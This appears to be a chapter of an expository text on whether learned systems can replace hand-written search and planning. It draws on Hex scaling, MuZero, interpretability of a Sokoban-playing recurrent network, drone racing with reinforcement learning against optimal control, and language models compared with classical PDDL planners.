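If training can store the results of search, a developer can choose whether to use computing power in training or during play. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, then tested networks on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold cut in computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. At this rate, a network that needs to search 225 positions per move could do without search after 100 times as much training.

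This saves computation overall only if the network plays enough games. Let T be the cost of training and P the total cost of all later play. After the trade, the costs are 10T and P/15, so the developer comes out ahead when

10T + P/15 < T + P, or P > 9.6T

A network that plays millions of games may pass this threshold easily, while one solving a single hard problem should search. Jones gives a similar reason for the difference between the two kinds of computation. A search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, but training has to improve the network's moves across every position it might encounter.

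Jones's best Hex networks could only match the hand-written program MoHex, because MoHex already plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Larger boards are harder for both kinds of program, and the training computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size. All of Jones's networks also learned using a 64-position search, including those that could later play without searching.

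### A learned model inside a hand-written search

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, keeps the search but learns its own substitute for the rules. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe three learned functions:

- An encoder turns what MuZero has observed so far into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers: s = h(observations).
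- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- A prediction function gives a policy and a value for any hidden state: (p, v) = f(s).

MuZero searches through hidden states rather than real positions. It is trained to predict rewards, values and policies several steps ahead. The hidden states don't have to resemble future boards or screens, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as MuZero's first lesson that a model can be useful without predicting what the world will look like. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, the model became slightly more accurate but MuZero's behaviour hardly changed.

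They then varied where MuZero used its search, on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated bodies, Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is full MuZero. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and chose its moves without search scored a median of 46.7%. Using a deeper search to compute the training targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using the search instead only to choose moves during training gave a median of 66.7%, because better moves led to more useful experience.

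Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps mainly during learning. Shallow searches did about as well as deep ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go. Planning alone did not make the system good at situations very different from its training.

This seems to conflict with the 2,130 Elo points that AlphaGo Zero lost without search. But most of the eight tasks were video games and control problems, where a well-trained agent can probably collect most of the reward by reacting, without planning ahead. In full-sized Go, a player can keep gaining Elo points as long as there are mistakes left to avoid.

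### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large level quickly.

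Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. Their network, DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out as a grid, like the board. Each layer updates the memory at every square using the contents of that square and its neighbours. In the main version, three layers run one after another, and this stack runs three times before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

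After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty, which had four boxes on a 10×10 grid. A large network without the recurrent memory solved 96%. Guez and colleagues also tried networks with some planning built in. One that simulated future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and one that imitated a classical planning method solved 56%. So the network with the least planning built in did best, much as Sutton would predict. But its designers had given it useful knowledge, because the grid-shaped memory suits a puzzle in which every push affects only nearby squares. With a memory that had no grid, the network solved only 74%.

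Some of the network's behaviour suggested planning. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5% when there were seven. It also did better with extra computation before its first move. When Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels while the network kept running, the solve rate rose by about 5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 4.7% gain from six extra steps in a retrained copy of the network. The extra computation mainly prevented early mistakes. Without it, the network failed some levels it could otherwise solve, because it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon and blocked the rest of the solution.

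The network had also learned to give itself more time to think. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network's plan for the boxes improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the network think for six steps before its first move removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still more and walked in circles less. No one had instructed it to delay, but a delay that prevented an irreversible mistake gained more reward than it lost.

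### Finding the plan

A network that benefits from extra time might still be following a complicated set of reflexes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans in the network's memory. They counted the network's behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

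Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board, so the information was already in the memory rather than computed by the probes. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, the network started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one.

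A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory directly. On 200 levels built for the purpose, they could steer the player into following a different plan by writing that plan into the memory. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 situations from difficult levels, and their edits changed the direction of a push as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have ruined the level. When they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any alternative push that did not obviously trap the box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

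### The recovered algorithm

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out how the network builds its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these are path channels, which store future moves. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box will be pushed right from that square or that the player will walk right from it, depending on the channel.

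Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target. The network first activates path channels next to the box and the target. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the route from both ends. When "down" is active on a square, a forward kernel activates "down" on the square below. A backward kernel works from the target towards the box, so when "right" is active on a square, it activates "right" on the square to the left. Other kernels pass activity from "down" to "right" where the route has to turn. These are weaker, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on. The plan is complete when the two pieces of the route meet.

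Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the kernels that extended the route carry the negative value back along it, erasing its last few steps. Another route can then grow from an earlier square, so the same weights both build and abandon plans. If two good routes remain, the path channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split, leaving only the slightly stronger route active. When the researchers cut the suppressing connections in a test level, both routes stayed active.

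The network also needs to store plans that cross, because two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions at different times. Separate long-term channels hold the plan for the later push until the first box has gone, and then that plan moves into the short-term channels.

The main evidence for this account comes from erasing parts of the network's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues set channels' stored values to zero at each step but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The drop from erasing the other channels suggests that the account is incomplete, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They studied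 one network in detail but found the same main parts in four separately trained networks.

They also used their account of the algorithm to improve the network. Activity in a path channel has to sustain itself over many squares, and the original network had learned to do this only for small boards. Multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4 made longer routes stable, and the network then solved a 40×40 level, which has sixteen times the area of its training levels. Someone who didn't know the algorithm would have had little reason to try this change, although a single level doesn't establish how well it works in general.

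Whether the algorithm counts as search depends on the definition. The network builds and compares alternatives, as a search does, but it compares them by a fallible rule of thumb. Bush and colleagues liken the algorithm to a bidirectional search that explores many routes in parallel. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the highest. A year later they argued that the values in the path channels do roughly this. These values do not measure the length of a route, even though the network lost reward for every step. The network normally picks a short route because that route is the first to connect the box to the target. The researchers exploited this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

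### Comparison with hand-written Sokoban solvers

A conventional Sokoban solver keeps an explicit record of the positions it has examined. With enough time and memory, some of these solvers are guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. The DRC network can drop a good route and never return to it, and it cannot prove that a level is impossible. Its advantage is speed, since it does the same small amount of computation before every move, however difficult the level is.

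Guez and colleagues tested a larger DRC network on levels that a similar network had failed to solve in ten attempts. The larger network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC network to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours. Because the tree search also relied on a network, this comparison is better evidence about the value of adding search than about hand-written solvers.

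Levels designed by people are a better test. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network, which accepted only 10×10 boards, and ran the modified network on a public collection of levels. It solved 221 of the 486 levels within its original limits, but only 64 of the 484 larger than 10×10 in both directions. It solved a 13×17 level from XSokoban, a standard set of 90 hard levels. Festival, a hand-written solver that Yaron Shoham and Jonathan Schaeffer described in 2020, was the first program to solve all 90. The replacement part may have weakened the network somewhat, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it. People still have good reason to use a hand-written solver for large Sokoban levels.

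### Learning a shorter search

Language models can also learn to search by writing out the steps as text. In 2024, Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A*, a classical search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the position with the lowest sum of path length so far and estimated length remaining. Each record listed the positions A* had considered, followed by the solution. Once the model had learned to write such records, it generated many for each puzzle. The researchers kept the short ones that still ended in an optimal solution, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process.

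Searchformer found the best solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. It started from a fixed algorithm and found a version with fewer steps that nobody had written. It probably wasn't faster, because a transformer has to generate many pieces of text to record one step that A* performs almost instantly. Unlike A*, it also doesn't guarantee the best solution.

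Other language models learned to backtrack without being trained on records of a search. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it developed much of this ability through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It sometimes writes that an approach has failed and returns to an earlier step. Bush and colleagues see this as similar to how the Sokoban network revises its plans. Such reasoning has not yet made language models good at every kind of search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models and chess, reports that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

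Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek built R1 from already wrote similar self-corrections before that training. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each one many attempts at every problem. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

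*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reported the opposite after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Both results may be right, since short training could strengthen strategies the model already has, while longer training could add new ones. Counting attempts is also an imperfect test, because a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

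The Sokoban network shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planning method from scratch, because its weights were random when training began. Language models are first trained on text that includes many examples of people noticing their mistakes and starting again, so it is much harder to tell whether reinforcement learning taught them to backtrack or only made them do it more often.

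## Why did a learned controller beat optimal control at drone racing?

In drone racing, a small aircraft with four rotors must fly through a series of gates in a set order as fast as possible without hitting anything. Its flight is less predictable than a game of chess or Sokoban, where the rules determine exactly what each move does. Air resistance changes with speed, the battery weakens under load, and a command takes a few hundredths of a second to have any effect. Any controller that plans ahead must therefore use a model that is partly wrong.

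*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with two methods from optimal control, which computes a machine's commands from a mathematical model of the machine. The network did better on a real drone, and the researchers ran further experiments to find out why.

### Planning a line and following it

Optimal control usually splits a race into two problems. A planner first computes a trajectory, a curve through the gates with a time attached to every point. A controller then keeps the drone as close to that trajectory as it can.

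The first of the two methods, trajectory tracking, works in this way. Its planner uses the drone's full equations of motion to find the fastest possible trajectory. This takes hours, so it has to happen before the flight. In the air, the drone uses model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, the controller predicts a short stretch of flight, finds the commands that minimise a cost, carries out only the first command, and starts again from the drone's new position. The cost is

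J = Σ ( ‖x − x_ref‖²_Q + ‖u − u_ref‖²_R )

Here x is the drone's predicted state (its position, speed and orientation) and u is the command. x_ref and u_ref are the planned values for the same moment, and the weights Q and R set how much each kind of deviation counts. Lap time does not appear in the formula, so the controller is only as fast as the plan. The fastest plan uses all the available motor power, which leaves very little for correcting errors.

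The second method, contouring control, keeps the planned path but drops the timetable. Its objective penalises distance from the path and rewards distance travelled along it, and the controller sets the speed for each part. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), which adapted the method to drone racing, notes that the path can be one the drone couldn't fly exactly. People still have to choose the path and decide how heavily to penalise leaving it.

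### Rewarding progress towards the gate

The learned controller has no planned path. It is a small network that takes in the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. During training, it received this reward at each step:

r = (distance to the gate before) − (distance to the gate after) − 0.01 × (rotation rate)

The network lost 10 points for crashing and earned 10 for finishing. A reward based on lap time, though more obvious, would have come only at the end of a lap, with little indication of which commands had helped.

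Ignoring the rotation penalty, a drone that starts 10 metres from a gate collects 10 points on the way there, however slowly it flies. Training still favours speed because it discounts later rewards, which makes the same points worth more when they come sooner, and because a faster drone passes more gates before the practice flight runs out of time.

Song and colleagues gave all three methods the same simple model of the drone. They tested each from 50 random starting positions in two simulators, one using that simple model and one with much more realistic aerodynamics, and then on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of flights that succeeded:

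| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was faster than the learned controller when its model of the drone was nearly right. Even then it often crashed, because the tests added a 40-millisecond delay and randomly varied the thrust and drag. With realistic aerodynamics, it mostly failed. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

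Engineers can make optimal control safer by giving up speed. In earlier work on the same track, trajectory tracking had completed every flight when its planner assumed weaker motors than the drone had, but it took 6.12 seconds per lap. Contouring control had averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The learned controller needed neither adjustment, but it failed in 15% of its real flights.

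### Testing the optimiser and the objective separately

Reinforcement learning might have won because it is better at optimising, or because it had a better objective to optimise. To test the first explanation, Song and colleagues trained a network to follow the planned trajectory, using the same objective as MPC. The network followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did. Both flew the optimal 4.9-second lap in the simple simulator, and both did badly in the realistic one. So reinforcement learning was no better than MPC when both had the same objective.

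They then used the same learning algorithm to train two networks with different objectives, one to follow the trajectory and the other to make progress towards the gates. Neither trained with randomly varied physics, so that couldn't explain any difference between them. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory-following network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

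Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning won because "it optimizes a better objective". The planned trajectory limited how well any controller that had to follow it could perform, whether the controller was hand-designed or learned.

The experiments support this well, but nobody ran MPC on the gate-progress objective, because classical optimal control needs a smooth objective and the crash penalty is a sudden jump. Being able to use an objective that isn't smooth is itself an advantage of the learned controller's optimiser, so the two explanations are harder to separate than the conclusion suggests.

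### Why rejoining the line can be slower

In an invented example, a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards the centre of a gate 40 metres ahead when a gust pushes the drone 2 metres to the side. Its motors can produce a total horizontal acceleration of at most 10 m/s², so accelerating sideways leaves less for accelerating forwards.

To rejoin its planned line within one second, the drone would have to accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² for half a second and brake equally hard for the other half. By Pythagoras, that leaves √(10² − 8²) = 6 m/s² for going forwards. If it instead took a new line to the gate, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² all the way, it would have about 9.95 m/s² for going forwards.

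| Choice | Distance from old line after 1 s | Progress towards gate after 1 s | Time to reach gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the old line | 0 m | 13.0 m | 2.22 s |
| Take a new line | 1.5 m | 15.0 m | 2.00 s |

A controller with a heavy penalty for leaving the line will rejoin it and lose about a fifth of a second, whereas the gate-progress reward is higher for the new line. This is a physical example of the containment argument, since a controller that has to return to its line can't use the better strategy, however well it optimises.

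The problem is worse when the plan also sets when the drone should reach each point. If the gust also slows the drone, the planned position keeps advancing, and the controller demands more power than the motors can supply to catch up. Song and colleagues describe how this can lead a drone to cut corners or crash.

Just before one of the gates, trajectory tracking valued positions by how close they were to the planned one, while the gate-progress network gave low values to positions near the edge of the gate, where a small disturbance could cause a crash. The network had learned to keep a safety margin from the penalty for crashing, although nobody had programmed one.

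### Races against people

In 2016, the winner of an early autonomous drone competition got through 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, according to *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field. Six years later, Song and colleagues' learned controller beat three professional pilots in time trials in Zurich. The pilots, two of whom had won international titles, had a week to practise and could use an identical drone. But 36 cameras around the hall gave the learned controller a large advantage by measuring the drone's position 400 times a second. The controller also reacted faster than a person.

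Swift, a related Zurich system that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, used a camera and motion sensors on the drone itself. It won several head-to-head races against each of three human champions and set the fastest time, according to the Robotics and Perception Group's *Drone Racing* page. During development, however, its designers relied on measurements from external cameras to correct for errors in its sensing.

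The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking and allowed each drone only one camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology, which knocked out three human world champions. It flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. Its semi-final opponent failed to finish that race but took 19.71 seconds in a later heat. Neither the drone nor the pilot recorded a finishing time in the final, so that win is little evidence of the drone's speed.

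In the next contest, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone in the deciding race of a best-of-nine final, according to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The best autonomous drones and the best pilots now seem to be closely matched, though so few races can't show which are better.

These races are also weaker evidence for learning than the headlines suggest. They compare a person with a whole machine, including its sensors and reaction time, and no optimal controller took part in the earlier matches against human pilots in Zurich. Much of the Delft drone is also hand-designed. One network picks out the gates in the camera image, but hand-written programs then find the corners of the gates and work out the drone's position. A second network then uses the result to set the motor speeds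 500 times a second.

Bahnam and colleagues see this division as a limitation. The control network was trained with the drone's exact position, which it never has in flight. They also had to add a penalty for looking away from the gates, because the network couldn't learn that its position estimate depended on seeing them. The estimated position is another hand-designed intermediate step, and they suggest training vision and control together as a possible solution.

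### What the simulator leaves out

These controllers all learned mostly or entirely in simulation. Reinforcement learning needs "millions of tries", Guido de Croon of the Delft team told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, and early in training most of them end in a crash. Song and colleagues' racing network needed only ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation because a simulator can fly hundreds of drones at once and simulated crashes require no repairs.

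A network can be trained only for problems that its simulator includes. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real lap times well but crashes much less well, because it left out the vision system's errors. The network that won the time trial in Abu Dhabi finished five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened when sharp turns and vibration exceeded what the accelerometer could measure, and the drone lost track of its position. The team fixed this by basing the position estimate on a hand-written model of the drone whenever the accelerometer's readings became implausible. The next three flights all succeeded.

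The network had also never trained with other drones on the track. In a race between four autonomous drones, its drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

### Failure on unseen tracks

A more basic weakness appears when the track changes. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, trained a network on a simple oval track with eight gates and tested it in simulation on six other tracks, none of which it completed. The network sees only the next two gates, so it doesn't memorise a map of the track, but it learns very little about sharp climbs or reversals from an oval.

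When Wang and colleagues moved the gates at random during training, the network completed only two of the six tracks. Many random layouts are too easy to teach the network anything or too hard for it to make progress. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to design the practice tracks. They rewarded it most for tracks of medium difficulty, measured by how many gates the racing network passed. The tracks therefore became harder as the racing network improved.

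With this training, one racing network completed all six tracks in every test, including real flights with external tracking. On four of the tracks, it was slower than networks trained only for that track. The gap was largest on the hardest track, where it took 10.2 seconds instead of 7.4. It was faster on the other two, so the specialist networks for those tracks had evidently not found the best strategy. The broader training took 12 hours. The network's success rate fell to 31% when two of the gates moved at 0.75 m/s.

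To adapt optimal control to a new track, engineers enter the new gate positions and compute a new path or trajectory, without retraining. However, the contouring controller that Song and colleagues tested had separate settings for each gate, so engineers might also have to retune it when the gates move.

### The reply from control engineering

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 comparison later helped to improve contouring control, the method that had lost. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) adds a tunnel for the drone to fly through, wide between the gates and narrow at them. The penalty for leaving the centre line is very small as long as the drone stays inside the tunnel, so the controller can choose its own line and take a new one after a disturbance. The team also used data from real flights to correct the drone model's aerodynamics. An automatic search then chose the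 controller's eight settings by comparing average lap times across up to 600 simulated trials of three laps each.

On the real drone, the new controller averaged 5.38 seconds a lap and completed all ten test flights. Song and colleagues' learned controller had averaged 5.35 seconds on the same track with an 85% success rate. The 0.03-second difference is far smaller than the variation between laps, so the learned controller no longer had a clear advantage in speed, and it was probably less reliable.

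This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning is the better method for racing, but it supports Song and colleagues' explanation. Optimal control caught up once engineers loosened the intermediate step and tuned the controller on lap time, their actual goal. At some gates, the new controller even cut closer to the corners than the learned one, which stayed near the centre because its reward measured the distance to the centre of each gate. That reward, which people had written, also ruled out some fast lines.

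Krinner and colleagues admit that their method takes considerably more engineering effort than reinforcement learning. The optimiser has to find an answer in time for every command, and engineers have to compensate for delays themselves. A mathematical proof shows that the drone will stay inside the tunnel, but it assumes walls that the controller can never cross. The proof doesn't strictly cover the version used in real flights, because the researchers replaced those walls with steep penalties so that the optimiser could still find an answer after a small error.

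Optimal control can also work without a planned path. Economic model predictive control (MPC) optimises the task's own objective, such as energy use or success. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is difficult because such objectives are often sparse or change abruptly, as when a drone crashes, and MPC's optimiser needs an objective that changes smoothly.

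The researchers instead trained a network to set the cost function. At each step, the network takes the drone's situation as input and outputs the coefficients of a smooth quadratic cost function, and MPC uses the drone's equations of motion to find the commands that minimise it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to how well the drone races, so the reward, unlike the cost function, doesn't have to be smooth. Like AlphaZero, the system combines a hand-written method of looking ahead with learned estimates of what to aim for. It matched the best purely learned controllers, at speeds of up to 21 m/s, and coped better than a network alone when the researchers changed the drone's mass or inertia after training.

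## Do language models now plan better than classical planners?

In classical planning, the description of the problem is exact, unlike the partly wrong model a racing drone has to fly with. Every action has a known effect, the starting situation is fully known, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. Researchers have been writing fixed algorithms for this, called classical planners, since the early 1970s. The same planner can route lorries, schedule lifts or solve puzzles without any change to its code. Language models can attempt the same tasks by reading the description and writing out a plan, using whatever method they choose, but until recently they were very bad at it.

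### A planning task in PDDL

Researchers usually describe planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of object, the facts that can hold and the possible actions. In an invented delivery domain, driving a truck might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
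  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The precondition is that the truck is in the first city and a road connects the two. The action's add effect makes it true that the truck is in the second city, and its delete effect removes the fact that the truck is in the first.

A separate task file gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here, one package has to go from Leeds to York and another from York to Leeds:

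```
(:objects truck1 - truck  leeds york - city  p1 p2 - package)
(:init (at truck1 leeds) (at p1 leeds) (at p2 york)
       (road leeds york) (road york leeds))
(:goal (and (at p1 york) (at p2 leeds)))
```

With similar actions for loading and unloading, the shortest plan has six actions: load p1, drive to York, unload p1, load p2, drive back, unload p2.

### How a classical planner searches

Larger tasks have too many possible situations, or states, to examine one by one. Ten cities, ten trucks and twenty packages give about 10³⁶ states, because each truck can be in any of the ten cities and each package can be in any of the ten cities or ten trucks. Planners therefore use best-first search, which keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the state that seems closest to the goal and adds to the list every state that one action can lead to from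 there.

A heuristic estimates which state is closest to the goal. It has to work in any domain, so programmers can't build in knowledge about trucks. Instead, the planner ignores delete effects, so that actions never undo anything, and solves this simplified problem. A truck that drives from Leeds to York, for example, is then in both cities at once. The simplified problem is much easier because nothing needs doing twice, and the length of its solution serves as the estimate.

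At the start of the example, the truck can either load p1 or drive to York empty:

| State | Actions in the relaxed problem | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 6 |
| After loading p1 | 4 | 5 |
| After driving to York empty | 5 | 6 |

All three estimates are one too low because the relaxed problem leaves out one of the drives. But they still rank the states correctly, so the search continues from the state where the truck is loaded.

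LAMA, a planner from 2010 that researchers still use as a standard baseline, combines this estimate with landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan, such as p1 being in the truck, and LAMA favours states with fewer landmarks left to reach. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) credits relaxed problems and landmarks with making planning practical at larger scales. Goebel and Zips (2025) explain in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that LAMA finds a plan quickly, then uses any remaining time to look for shorter ones.

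### Valid plans and shortest plans

A planner is sound if every plan it returns works, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model is not guaranteed to be either. The classical planner LAMA is both in principle, although completeness assumes unlimited time and memory.

LAMA does satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan. Optimal planning requires a shortest plan, or the cheapest if some actions cost more than others. Optimal planners mostly use A*, the search algorithm that Searchformer learned to shorten. A* guarantees a shortest plan if its heuristic h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates:

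h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s

Here h*(s) is the minimum number of actions needed to reach the goal from s. If h(s) were higher than h*(s) for a state on the shortest route, A* might return a longer plan before exploring that state.

The length of the shortest solution to the relaxed problem is an admissible estimate, meaning it is never too high, because any real plan also works when actions undo nothing. But finding that shortest solution is very hard. LAMA instead uses a relaxed solution it can find quickly, which may be longer, so its estimates can be too high. This does little harm when any valid plan is acceptable.

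### The case that language models can't plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. The models of the time could not reliably solve even small tasks. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), the group argued that the models could not work out how actions change a situation and instead retrieved similar material from their training data. Kambhampati and colleagues added in 2024 that language models could help a planner, for example by suggesting heuristics, but could not produce correct plans on their own because they had no internal model of the world.

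One way to test this argument is to replace every name in a task, such as "truck" or "load", with a random string. The logic stays the same, so a classical planner performs exactly as before, but a system that matches familiar patterns loses most of its clues. Early language models failed almost completely on such tasks.

The first models trained to reason at length did better. Goebel and Zips tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 tasks from past planning competitions. The two best, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a classical planning system, solved 97.9% using LAMA's search. Eight of the nine models solved nearly all the lift tasks, but none solved more than 4 of the 14 tasks with a robot bartender, or more than 1 of the 19 with a robot tidying a house. The tasks had been public for years, so the models may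 have seen some solutions in training.

### The comparison on 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) avoided this problem by generating new tasks. They created 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's range of sizes. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, which involve restacking towers of blocks, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than a thousand actions.

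Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program. The classical planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar (fast planning track) and Scorpion Maidu (satisficing track). They had 30 minutes per task. VAL, a standard validation program, checked every plan.

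Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026 that Corrêa and colleagues added in an update, solved the most tasks:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
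| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

OpenAI's models improved very quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the last increase to GPT-5's training for reasoning problems. These results make it hard to maintain that language models can't plan.

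But Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, with one attempt per task, and it depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Running all three classical planners on every task would solve at least 253, the total from taking the best planner in each domain. Adding Gemini would raise that minimum to 282, because the language model and the planners are strong on different tasks.

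### Why the scores differ by domain

In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. A worker who arrives with too few spanners can't go back for more.

This misleads a planner that relies on the relaxed problem, where using a spanner doesn't wear it out. Suppose there are two loose nuts and the worker has one spanner, with another at his feet. One spanner is enough in the relaxed problem, so picking up the other doesn't lower the estimated distance to the goal, while walking towards the gate does. The search therefore moves the worker on without the second spanner. It can return to earlier states, but it first spends time on dead ends that seem close to the goal.

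This probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 of the Spanner tasks, although Corrêa and colleagues did not test it. Work on optimal planning provides some support. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used a heuristic for Spanner that detects when too few spanners remain within reach. Their planner solved 72 of 90 Spanner tasks, compared with 30 for the best general-purpose optimal planner, and they attribute the gain to this check.

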